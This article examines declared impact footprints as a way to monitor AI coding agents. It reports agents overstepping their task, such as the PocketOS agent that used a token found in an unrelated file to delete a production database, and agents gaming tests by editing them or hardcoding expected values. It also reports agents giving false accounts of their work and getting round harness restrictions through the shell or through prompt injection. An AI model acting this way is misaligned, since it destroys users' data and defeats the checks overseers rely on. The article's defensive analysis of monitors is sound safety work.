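# Declared impact footprints as a check on autonomous AI agents

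## Why agents change things nobody asked them to change

A declared impact footprint is a list an AI agent makes, before it acts, of the files, systems, data and permissions it expects to touch. A monitor outside the agent records what the agent then touches and flags any difference from the list. The idea responds to a failure that users of these systems know well, in which an agent given a small job alters or destroys something unrelated while doing it.

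"Agent" here means a large language model connected to tools. The model itself can only read and write text, so to act on a computer it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file". A separate program, the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used harnesses for programming. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times, typically with the same permissions on the machine as the person who started it.

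### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, wrote about thirty hours later.

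The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that Railway would also accept it for destructive operations. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system ran it immediately, with no confirmation step, deleting the production data on the volume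 along with the volume's backups. By Crane's account, all this took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's statement, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a workspace or a project existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. Railway also conceded that a deletion through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the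 same deletion through the API took effect immediately. It has since given the API the same delay.

When Crane demanded a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science's news report *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly cautions that language models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them. The agent's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it acted, though the gap between the task and the effect is clear without it.

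### What the text of a command leaves out

The agent's request identified the volume by a string beginning `3d2c42fb`. Someone reading the request could see that it would delete a volume, but not whether the volume held test data or a company's live records, or that backups would be deleted too. Most of what coding agents do is similarly hard to judge from the request alone.

A harness supplies its own tools for common operations such as reading, writing and searching files. Because the harness does that work itself, it can check which file a call names and refuse the call. For everything else, it supplies a shell tool, which passes whatever line the model writes to the shell. The shell is the program that runs text commands, such as `rm` to delete a file or `make` to build a program. A command's effects depend on its arguments, the state of the machine, and any scripts it sets off.

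*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If one of the project's outside packages is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and rewrite the user's shell settings. A user asked to approve the command sees only `cargo build`. The command `python3 setup.py` is just as opaque, since it runs whatever the file contains. Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

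Many different commands can also have the same effect. A harness that screens command text to prevent deletion has to catch `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many less common alternatives, any of which may appear in the middle of a chain of other commands.

### What 290 reports contain

Zhong and colleagues then collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

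They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (attacks that someone had shown to work) and 83 weaknesses (flaws for which nobody had shown an impact). To label causes and consequences, they analysed 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290. They then checked the agent's labels against their own for those 100 and reviewed its output while refining the definitions.

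Among the 207 incidents and exploits, the most common harm was overwriting, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with stubs, cut files to zero bytes or put generated data where real content had been. Deletion made up 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, into system files, the user's personal files or stored credentials. Some access outside the project is unavoidable, since programs read settings from the home directory and package managers write to shared folders. A rule confining every agent to its project folder would therefore break much ordinary work.

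In the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, for example by inventing test results, in 11%. Among users whose awareness the reports reveal, 83% noticed the damage straight away. The true share is probably lower, because people who never notice a loss do not report it; the cases in which users never noticed came from security researchers. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were wholly or partly beyond repair, and another 29% took substantial effort to put right.

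These reports don't show how often agents make changes nobody asked for. People post about disasters and not about sessions that went fine, and a popular harness will collect more complaints than an obscure one. Measuring the rate would take controlled tests. The collection does establish that the failure takes many forms and turns up across rival products, and that the agent that caused it often doesn't mention it. Such failures continued after March. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

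Knowing the causes helps in judging a remedy. Across all 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. Many reports have more than one cause.

The most common problem on the model's side was an action that did not fit the request. In 76 reports the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted archived. In 50 it understood the goal but did more than was asked. For example, one agent was told to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another 27 involved a botched command, like the tilde. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 38 reports. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the model's input, because harnesses condense the earlier part of a long session to make room. A better model would not fix that, since no model can follow an instruction missing from its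 input. In 21 reports the model obeyed text that an attacker had planted in a file or web page, a technique known as prompt injection.

Harnesses failed mostly by guarding the wrong thing. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a restriction on a built-in tool by using the shell, for instance by printing a forbidden file with `cat`. Filters on command text failed in 52 reports. Another measure, sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach, was involved in 41. Sandboxes blocked legitimate work, which pushed users to switch them off, and they didn't protect the files inside the boundary. Fixed permissions in general were a contributing factor in 130 reports. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

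The harness may outrank the model in this count partly because the count includes 83 weaknesses, which are recorded flaws rather than events. Still, the reports attributed to users also point to the harness. In 80 reports the user had set the harness to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the user approved a command whose text gave no useful idea of its effects.

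Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably determine what a command will do to the filesystem. This is a strong reason to have something other than the agent record what happened, but it is also a reason to doubt that the agent could have declared an accurate footprint beforehand.

### The frame problem

Specifying what an action leaves unchanged was a problem long before coding agents. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to express in logic what a reasoning program would need to know about actions. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book, dials it and gets into conversation. The obvious premises did not prove that the conversation would happen, because they did not guarantee that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as an assumption. They noted that *n* possible actions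 and *m* facts that might vary could require as many as *m* × *n* such statements. This is the frame problem, in which a specification has to cover both what an action changes and what it leaves the same, which is nearly everything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical version of the problem is more or less solved for logic-based AI. Roughly, a program can assume that an action changes only what its description says it changes. But this assumption is only as reliable as the description, and nobody gives a coding agent a complete description of what a build script does.

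Software engineers also met the problem when writing formal specifications. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued in *"And nothing else"* that many of these specifications are unwieldy because they have no way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else". In software engineering, the postcondition covers the change the task requires, and the frame condition covers what must stay unchanged.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies postconditions and frame conditions to agents. One task in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps for testing agents, is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so a coworker got two requests for the same money, and AppWorld's automatic tests still passed the run. The tests checked that each expected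 request existed and that no old one had changed, but they did not count the new ones. The run met the postcondition, because every wanted request was sent, but it broke the frame condition that nothing else should change. A user's instruction to an agent usually has the same gap as those tests, because it states the wanted change without adding that everything else should stay the same.

### Terms and rival approaches

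A declared footprint is an attempt to get that unspoken part in writing, from the agent: the items on the list may change, and by implication nothing else should. The terms are easiest to see on a case. Suppose the PocketOS agent had first declared that it would edit a staging settings file and delete one staging volume, and then had done what it did in April without ever opening the settings file. (The declaration is invented; the agent made none.)

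| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared footprint | The resources and kinds of access an agent says, before acting, that it will use or change | Edit the settings file; delete a staging volume |
| Actual footprint | The resources and kinds of access that something other than the agent records while the action runs | Read an unrelated file; use the token in it; delete a volume with production data and backups |
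| Undeclared effect | An item in the actual footprint that is missing from the declared one | The unrelated file, the token, the production data, the backups |
| Unused declaration | An item in the declared footprint that the action never touched | The settings file |
| Task scope | What the user authorised, whether stated or implied | Routine work in staging, with no deletion of volumes |

Divergence is the difference between the declared and the actual footprint, in either direction. Task scope needs its own row because an agent can declare something the user never authorised. If the volume had really been a staging volume, deleting it would have matched the declaration but still exceeded the task. An agent that deletes files it should have archived could also declare the deletion accurately. By contrast, the agent that deleted a home directory because of a tilde would have declared one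 file and touched thousands.

Declaring is one of four approaches to the problem. The agent states in advance what it will change, and a monitor compares that with what it actually changes. A second approach penalises impact during training. The agent loses reward according to an impact measure, a number for how much it has changed its environment relative to a baseline, such as the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. A third approach sets limits from outside, so the agent doesn't have to state its intent and a monitor only has to enforce a bound. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) expresses this as a rule that an action's actual effects must lie within those the monitor verified as requested. The fourth approach lets the agent act on a staged copy and holds the changes back until someone has reviewed the difference. Zhong and colleagues built this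 into a filesystem named YoloFS.

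## The case for making the agent declare its effects first

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a web application's logging library. Before starting, the agent declares that it will edit three files and download a package from one network host. A monitor then records that the agent edited five files and read a credential. The two extra edits and the credential read don't prove that something went wrong, but they give the developer three specific things to look into. The developer might not have learned of them from the text of the commands or from the agent's own summary of the job.

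### What a declaration adds

Fixed permissions have to cover every job the agent might get, so a coding agent tends to have access to the whole project and often to much more. A declaration covers a single job. The one for the logging upgrade lists four items and lapses once the upgrade is finished. Many companies already expect something similar of human engineers, who file a change request before they work on a live system.

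NIST, the US government's standards institute, raised the same difficulty in the context of access control. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an organisation can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to record actions and intent in a tamper-proof log. These questions come from a draft concept paper, so they show that NIST's staff regard the problem as open, not that they favour declarations.

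A declaration can also expose a misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when appropriate. But an agent that has confidently misread the request won't ask. If the harness requires a declaration, the agent still has to state that it will delete 140 files, and a user who wanted them sorted into folders can stop it. Even an inaccurate declaration can help. If the PocketOS agent had declared that it would delete a staging volume, someone could have stopped it, because the task didn't call for deleting anything.

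Declarations only work if somebody reads them. Users who set their harness to approve everything might also approve declarations without reading them. But reading one list per task is less work than answering hundreds of prompts, and a harness can check part of the list automatically, for example by always stopping when it includes a deletion.

The check also doesn't depend on knowing what the agent was thinking, because whether a file changed is a fact regardless of how the agent explains it. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard format for declarations. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and has no official standing. Sato calls the agent's statement a declaration and not a proof, because a compromised agent can still file a false one. But if the agent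 then acts differently, there is a record of the contradiction.

Declaring effects adds little to an agent's work. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that requires coding agents to label each shell command with one of seven kinds of act, such as `collect-info`, `change-state` or `cleanup`, and to give a reason at least 20 characters long. That amounts to about a sentence per command. The two models they tested made medians of 8 and 16 tool calls per task, so the extra text for a typical task would fill a paragraph or two.

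### From the declaration to the response

A full declaration has an entry for each resource, with the kind of access, the quantity, the duration and the permissions required. For the upgrade, one entry might be an edit to `pyproject.toml`, the file that lists the packages the application uses. The agent would declare that it will change one line, finish within ten minutes and need write access to the project folder. Quantity is easy to overlook but sometimes matters most. Without it, an agent asked to remove duplicates can truthfully declare that it will delete files in the project, whether it will delete a dozen duplicates or 90% of the project, which is how much one Cursor user lost.

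EPISTEME collects only a label and a reason. Sato's format collects more, including the name of the action, the object it applies to, the goal, the reasoning and the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither requires a list of everything the action will change, so both are partial versions of a declared footprint.

The harness has to freeze the declaration before the first effect, or the agent could fit it to what it had already done. In EPISTEME, the label and the reason are arguments of the shell tool. If either is missing or malformed, the harness sends the model an error instead of running the command. In Sato's design, the component that enforces the rules signs the declaration and writes it to an append-only log before checking whether the action is allowed.

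Plans can change during a task. If the agent discovers that `audit.py` calls a function that the new library has renamed, it needs a way to declare the extra edit before making it. The monitor should keep the old list alongside the new one so a reviewer can see what the agent added and when. Declaring effects command by command, as in EPISTEME, makes such surprises rarer because the agent has less to foresee. But declaring them for the whole task lets the user spot a misread request before any work begins.

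The actual footprint has to come from something the agent can neither edit nor bypass. EPISTEME runs commands in a sandbox that confines them to the project folder and cuts off the network. Before and after every call, it computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do, and records the results in a journal outside the sandbox. This method detects lasting changes to the files however the command is worded, but it can't detect reads, because reading a file doesn't change its hash. In the logging example, it would detect all five edits but not the reading of the credential.

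*Kairos* (2026) places the monitor at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system, because a monitor in the layer that hands out tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. A build script, for example, can open any number of files after a single tool call. A monitor at the boundary covers those file accesses too, as long as the agent has no other channel to the outside.

Comparing the two lists is simple arithmetic. To keep the example small, suppose the monitor counts only the files the agent changed, the credentials it read and the network hosts it contacted.

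| Item | Declared | Recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pyproject.toml`, the list of packages | Edit | Edit | Match |
| `uv.lock`, their exact versions | Edit | Edit | Match |
| `logging_config.py` | Edit | Edit | Match |
| `packages.example.com`, the company's package server | Download | Nothing | Unused declaration |
| `audit.py` | Nothing | Edit | Undeclared effect |
| `test_audit.py` | Nothing | Edit | Undeclared effect |
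| Access token for the package server | Nothing | Read | Undeclared effect |

Precision is the share of declared items that the agent touched. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because the agent never contacted the package server. Recall is the share of touched items that the agent had declared, which is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Unused declarations lower precision and undeclared effects lower recall, so the two figures measure the two kinds of mismatch separately.

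The result depends on what counts as an item. Suppose the agent had declared that it would only read `logging_config.py`, and then edited it. A monitor that compares only file names would still find three matches. One that also compares the kind of access would find two, and precision would fall to 50% and recall to 33%. The stricter comparison is better because the problem is often that an agent rewrote a file it said it would only read.

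A high score can also hide a serious undeclared effect. If the package manager had written another 94 files and the agent had declared each one, recall would have risen to 97 out of 100 with the token still undeclared. Precision and recall are useful for judging how well an agent predicts its effects across many tasks, but for a single task the reviewer needs the list of differences between declared and actual effects.

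An undeclared effect is the obvious concern, but a declared effect that never occurs also matters, because the agent may have skipped something. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, includes a component that compares the agent's stated plan with a record of what ran. It reports extra, missing and reordered steps, as well as operations that the model claimed to have performed but did not. If an agent declares that it will run the tests and the record contains no test run, the user should know before trusting the agent's summary.

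Sato's comparison is much narrower. After the action, the enforcing component checks whether the name of the executed action exactly matches the declared name. A payment declared as `ProcessPayment` and executed as `ProcessPayment` passes, whatever else changed. This check can detect that an agent was hijacked between declaring and acting, but not that the action had a side effect.

The right response to a mismatch depends on the item and on when the monitor finds it. For the edited test file, logging the difference for later review may be enough. EPISTEME does this in its monitor mode, which records every finding and stops nothing. The edit to `audit.py` might warrant a question to the developer. Sato's stricter design raises a critical alert on any mismatch and suspends the session until a person decides. Because nobody can undo a leak, blocking may be appropriate for the token, provided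 the monitor intercepts the attempt to read it.

EPISTEME also has a guardrail mode, which blocks a command before it runs if it is labeled read-only but contains an operation such as `rm`. Like other filters on command text, this check is less reliable than comparing the label with the command's actual effects, but that comparison is available only after the command has finished. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that a stricter harness could then stop the agent or restore the files.

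Only some effects can be undone. *Kairos* distinguishes changes to stored data, which a monitor can hold back and later discard, from effects on other parties. The monitor can delay an outgoing message if the agent doesn't need the reply. If the agent does need it, the monitor has to allow or block the message before it is sent. When the monitor refuses an effect it was holding, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise carry on as if the effect had taken place.

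### What EPISTEME caught

Bobadilla and colleagues tested their harness on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating. Each task describes a function to write and supplies tests for it, but at least one test contradicts the description. The right response is to report the faulty test. The researchers ran two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on 206 tasks each. The agent cheated in 49 of the 400 runs that finished. In 16 it altered the test file, and in 33 it tailored its code to the faulty test, for instance by returning the expected value for that one input.

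The journal exposed 44 of the 49 (90%). In all 44, the agent had stated the cheat in its declared reason. In one case, it wrote that it would add "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". Two people had to read the reasons to find such statements, so this part of the check was not automatic.

The automatic comparison of labels with effects did far worse. It found a contradiction in only 3 runs, in which the agent had edited the test file with a shell command labelled as read-only or as undoing an earlier change. The reasons had already revealed the cheating in those runs, so the comparison exposed nothing new. This is partly because the agents labelled 96% of their shell commands as read-only and made most of their edits with the harness's file tools. The harness labels those edits itself, so a mismatch there wouldn't show that the agent had made a false statement.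 Bobadilla and colleagues note that requiring agents to label their file edits would close this gap.

A list of resources would have helped with some of the cheating but not most of it. If an agent declares one source file and then edits the tests, the tests appear as an undeclared effect. That could have caught the 16 runs with altered tests, unless the agent had declared the test file too. In the other 33, the agent put the wrong code in the file it was supposed to change, so its declared and actual footprints could match.

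### Scoring severity with ActionClaim

Comparing lists doesn't show how serious a difference is. The open-source library Aegis tries to measure this with a design called ActionClaim, in which the agent rates the impact of its own action and a separate component rates it again. Aegis' *The Justification Gap in 14,285 Tau-Bench Tool Calls* describes the design and a trial of it. Aegis is a single-maintainer project, started by Dongha Koo in March 2026 according to its package page, and is not an established standard. It is still worth examining because it reduces the comparison to an exact formula.

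Each ActionClaim has three parts. The agent writes the first, which contains the proposed action, its target, the justification, the goal, the preconditions and the declared impact. The library freezes this part when the agent creates it, so that no later step can change it. The second part holds the assessment, which only the assessor component may fill in. Code review and unit tests enforce that rule, rather than the programming language. The third part, also frozen, records which agent delegated the work to which. If a sub-agent has a higher trust level than the agent that delegated to it, Aegis blocks the action regardless of the scores.

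Impact consists of six numbers between 0 and 1. They cover destructivity, data exposure, resource consumption, privilege escalation, reversibility and autonomy depth, which is the length of the chain of delegation. A higher score counts as more impact in every case, so a high "reversibility" evidently means that the action is hard to undo. If *d* is the declared score on a dimension and *a* the assessed score, then

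gap = min(1, √(Σ max(0, *a* − *d*)²) / √6)

where the sum runs over the six dimensions. The formula takes the amount by which the agent understated each one, squares these amounts, adds them up and takes the square root. Dividing by √6 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent declared nothing and the assessor gave the maximum on every dimension. Aegis approves the action if the gap is at most 0.15, asks a human if it is above 0.15 and at most 0.40, and blocks the action above that.

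If the assessor scores an action at 0.8 for destructivity and 0.7 for data exposure, but the agent declared 0.1 and 0, the agent has understated both dimensions by 0.7. The squares of these gaps add up to 0.98, whose square root is about 0.990. Dividing by √6 (about 2.449) gives 0.404, which is just high enough for Aegis to block the action.

If an agent understates only one dimension, the gap is that single difference divided by √6, or about 2.449. The gap then exceeds the blocking threshold of 0.40 only if the difference exceeds about 0.98. An agent could declare no destructivity for an action that the assessor scores at 0.95, and Aegis would ask a human instead of blocking it. Aegis would approve an understatement of up to 0.37 without asking anyone. This happens because dividing by √6 lets five irrelevant dimensions dilute the one that matters. A rule based on the largest single understatement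 would not have this problem. Aegis' maintainer also chose the thresholds only by inspection.

Overstating its impact does not increase an agent's gap, because an agent that exaggerates is assumed to be cautious. An agent that declared 1 on every dimension would therefore always get a gap of zero.

The rules bar the assessor from reading the declared impact, so the agent can't use its own numbers to influence the assessment. A unit test confirms that two claims that differ only in declared impact receive the same assessment. But the assessor does read the proposed action, the target and the preconditions, which the agent also fills in. The harness, rather than the agent, must supply the action's name and target for the assessment to be a number the agent cannot influence, as Aegis presents it.

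According to Aegis' *Architecture*, the library also evaluates the claim before executing the action. The gap is therefore a difference between two forecasts, one from the agent and one from a set of rules about words in tool names and arguments. In the logging example, the assessor could detect the access token only if a name or an argument hinted at it. A recorder would detect the token when something read it.

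The maintainer ran the trial on recordings from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. The recordings contain 14,285 tool calls from 1,960 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The agents had not declared any impact, so the maintainer set every declaration to zero, which made the gap equal to the assessed impact. The trial therefore tested the assessor but not the accuracy of agents' declarations.

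Aegis approved 90.3% of the calls, sent 9.7% to a human and blocked none. The highest score, 0.367, went to `find_user_id_by_email`, a tool that looks up a customer's ID and changes nothing. It scored 0.9 for data exposure because the word "email" is on the assessor's lists of actions that export data, outside destinations and personal information. Its 695 calls made up half of all escalations. Another 283 were handovers to a human representative, which a safety check shouldn't discourage. Only about 400 were calls to change a flight reservation or send a certificate. Meanwhile, the assessor approved more than 1,700 calls that changed customers' addresses or modified, exchanged or returned their orders. Customers may well have wanted those changes, but the assessor doesn't read their requests.

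For both models, about 15% of airline calls needed a human, compared with 7% to 8% of shop calls. The score depends far more on the names of each business's tools than on what the agents did.

Aegis calls 9.7% a worst case that honest declarations would reduce, and argues that sending a harmless call to a human is an inconvenience rather than a failure. But an honest agent would declare little or no impact for an email lookup, so that false alarm would remain. Humans would also be interrupted more often than Aegis suggests. It says about 10% of runs had at least one escalated call, but it also reports a median of 0.173 for the highest gap in each run. That is above the threshold of 0.15, so at least half the runs would have stopped for a human.

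### Stellar, where the footprint is binding

Stellar is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can run smart contracts, programs that read and change entries in the ledger, such as account balances. Every transaction that calls a smart contract must include a footprint. Stellar's developer documentation defines this as a set of ledger keys (the addresses of individual entries), each marked read-only or read-write. The footprint must cover the contract that the user calls and every contract called as a result.

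Stellar doesn't expect users to work this out themselves. The user's software first sends the transaction to a simulator, which runs it on a temporary copy of the ledger where the contract can read and write any entry. The simulator records each key the contract uses, discards the results and returns the list of keys, which the software attaches to the real transaction. The simulator also returns the authorisations the transaction needs and, according to Stellar, estimates of quantities such as processor instructions and bytes read or written. The network calculates fees from the declared quantities, so overstating them can raise the fee.

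The network rejects the real transaction on arrival if its footprint is invalid. Otherwise, the contract runs but can load or store only the listed entries. If it tries to use any other entry, the transaction fails when the network applies it to the ledger, as Stellar describes, and the network discards all its effects. Under this rule, the logging upgrade would have stopped at the first undeclared item, and its earlier edits would have been reversed.

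An accurate list can still go out of date. For example, a contract might pay whoever is first in a queue. The simulation finds Alice first and lists the key for her balance. Before the network runs the real transaction, someone else pays Alice, and Bob moves to the front. The contract now needs Bob's balance, which is not on the list, so the transaction fails and the software has to simulate it again. The failure is nobody's fault and does no damage, but the user has to wait.

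Stellar also separates the footprint from permission. If a contract is designed to drain an account, the simulator accurately lists that account's balance. The list ensures the transaction touches no other entries. It is up to the account's owner to refuse to sign.

This system shows that strict enforcement of declared footprints can work, but it depends on conditions that an ordinary computer doesn't meet. Everything a contract can change is stored under its own key in a single ledger, and the contract can't bypass the check. A program on a laptop can write files, start other programs, read credentials and contact remote servers. Each kind of resource needs its own naming scheme and its own recorder.

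Stellar can also discard a failed transaction easily, because doing so leaves the ledger unchanged. On an open computer, a monitor can restore a file but can't recall an email or undo a request already sent to another company's server.

The most important difference is who writes the list. Stellar's simulator produces it by running the actual code and recording what happens, so neither the user nor the contract has to predict it. The real run will match unless the relevant entries have changed in the meantime. A declaring agent has to write its list before it has seen the code run, and often before it has decided which commands to use. It chooses each step after reading the result of the last, so when it declares the effects of the logging upgrade, there is not yet a program containing the edit to `audit.py` for a simulator to run.

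## What change management shows about declaring scope

Engineers at most large organisations already have to state what they will change before they touch a live system. They file a change request, somebody approves it, and somebody checks the result afterwards. This practice, called change management, is the closest thing to a long trial of declared footprints, with people in the agent's place. It exists largely because changes break things. According to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, failed technology changes account for a quarter of the high-severity incidents at the firms it reviewed.

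### One change request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop keeps its database on two servers. The primary handles orders, and the finance team runs sales reports on a replica, which holds a live copy of the data. An engineer wants to remove an index from the orders table. An index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, but the database has to update it with every new order, so an unused index wastes time and disk space. The primary's usage counter for this index has been at zero for three months.

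The request opens with a description of the change and the reason for it, then lists the affected items: the index, the orders table and the primary. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems that many companies also follow, covers this process in a control called CM-3. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need control, approve or reject each proposal, document the decision, carry out what it approved and keep records. The organisation can choose the layout of the request.

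The next step is the impact analysis, which NIST's control CM-4 requires before the change is made. People with the right expertise read the system's design documents and operating procedures to work out what new risks the change creates, including risks to suppliers. CM-4 covers only security and privacy, though companies usually consider outages too. An optional enhancement adds a trial in a separate test environment. At the shop, the analyst notes that removing an index briefly locks the orders table, and proposes doing it at 3 a.m.

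Somebody then has to approve the request. Traditionally, this was done by a change advisory board, a committee that met every week or two. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, now recommends matching the approval to the risk. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* lists the current edition's categories. "Standard" changes are routine, well understood and approved in advance. "Normal" changes, like the shop's, are assessed in proportion to their risk and go to a designated authority, which may be a colleague or even an automated test. "Emergency" changes fix a major incident and have to happen as soon as possible. ITIL also renamed the practice "change enablement". Karu (2023), in *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement*, explains that changes once took months but now take seconds, hours or days, so the practice is more about supporting changes than preventing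 them.

A harness could sort an agent's declared changes into the same categories, with routine edits approved in advance.

The request also needs a rollback plan. NIST covers this in a neighbouring control, CM-2, which has an enhancement for keeping earlier versions of a system's configuration. The shop's engineer saves the index's definition so that the database can rebuild the index, and notes that rebuilding would take several hours. Once the request is approved, the engineer runs a single command at 3 a.m. Some organisations use software that blocks any change until it is approved, which is another of CM-3's enhancements.

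The last step is the review. NIST has separate enhancements for checking that the affected safeguards still work and for looking for unauthorised changes. The shop's log shows that the command removed only one index, as declared in the request. On Monday morning, however, the sales reports take twenty minutes instead of two seconds. They run on the replica and relied on the index there, but the replica copied the index's removal from the primary. Each server counts only its own queries, so the primary's counter never recorded the reports.

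The request correctly identified what the engineer would change but was wrong about what depended on it. A declared footprint would have had the same fault, and a monitor comparing it with the actual footprint would have found no difference. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes ITIL's wider definition of a change, which covers anything added, modified or removed that could have "a direct or indirect effect on services". By that definition, the request should have listed the sales reports as affected. An agent's declaration could include a second list naming what relies on the things it will change, though that list would be harder to write and to check.

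Change management also doesn't rely on the author of the request to foresee everything. A NIST enhancement puts security and privacy specialists on the reviewing body because configuration changes "can have unintended side effects" that may affect security or privacy. Unless somebody else reviews the list, an agent that declares its own footprint does both the engineer's job and the analyst's. Research on predicting software changes has found mixed results for how well people do the analyst's job.

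### Plans that software computes

For cloud systems, software can list the items a change would affect. Engineers using Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers, networks and databases, write files that describe the infrastructure they want. The command `terraform plan` compares those files with what exists and lists each resource that Terraform would create, change or delete. A person reads the plan, or a program checks it against company rules, such as a ban on deleting databases. The command `terraform apply` then makes the changes.

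In a HashiCorp tutorial, the engineer saves a Terraform plan to a file, reviews it and then applies that file. The plan is a declaration fixed before anything changes. If Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` creates a new one and prompts the engineer to approve it.

Someone may also change the infrastructure outside Terraform, perhaps by resizing a server on the cloud provider's website. Engineers call the resulting difference drift. They can detect it by running a plan in refresh-only mode, which compares Terraform's record with the real resources and proposes no changes to those resources. Drift detection finds undeclared effects, but only after they have happened and only on resources that Terraform manages. If Terraform had managed the PocketOS volume, a refresh would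 have reported it missing only after the data was gone. A refresh would not show a server that someone had created by hand, because Terraform has no record of it.

The plan also has gaps. HashiCorp's tutorial includes a resource that generates a random name. The plan shows that the name will be two words joined by a hyphen, but lists the name itself as "(known after apply)" because it hasn't been generated yet. Cloud providers assign many values in this way, such as a new server's identifier. One unknown value can also make others unknown. In an example from HashiCorp's *Terraform concepts*, one resource needs the identifier of another that doesn't exist yet, so a value in the dependent resource is unknown too. Terraform normally looks up existing data while planning, but it postpones a lookup until the apply phase if the lookup depends on a value that is still unknown, according to a reply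 to Amit in *Data shown in plan output*.

Cloud Posse's *Terraform unknown at plan time* explains that computing every detail in advance would be impractical, so an engineer can approve a plan that shows a value will change but not what it will become. Unknown values can also make a plan list more changes than are needed. Spacelift's *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied* (2024) describes a plan with four changes, of which Terraform made only one because the other values turned out not to need changing. Three of the four declared changes were unused, a precision of 25%, although nothing had gone wrong. A monitor that treated every unused declaration as suspicious would raise false alarms even when software had computed the list.

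The largest gap in Terraform's plans concerns provisioners, which run scripts or commands as part of setting up a resource. An older version of HashiCorp's documentation says that a plan can't include their actions "because they can in principle take any action". Terraform can compute the rest of a plan because engineers describe the result they want in a restricted language, and because Terraform has a definition of each kind of resource. HashiCorp now tells users to exhaust every alternative before resorting to a provisioner. A coding agent's shell commands have the same problem, but the agent can't treat them as a last resort.

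### Whether approval prevents failures

The best-known evidence suggests that formal approval by outsiders doesn't make changes much safer, which weakens one argument for making agents ask for it. This evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals about how they work and how well their systems perform. One of its measures is the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause an outage or need a repair.

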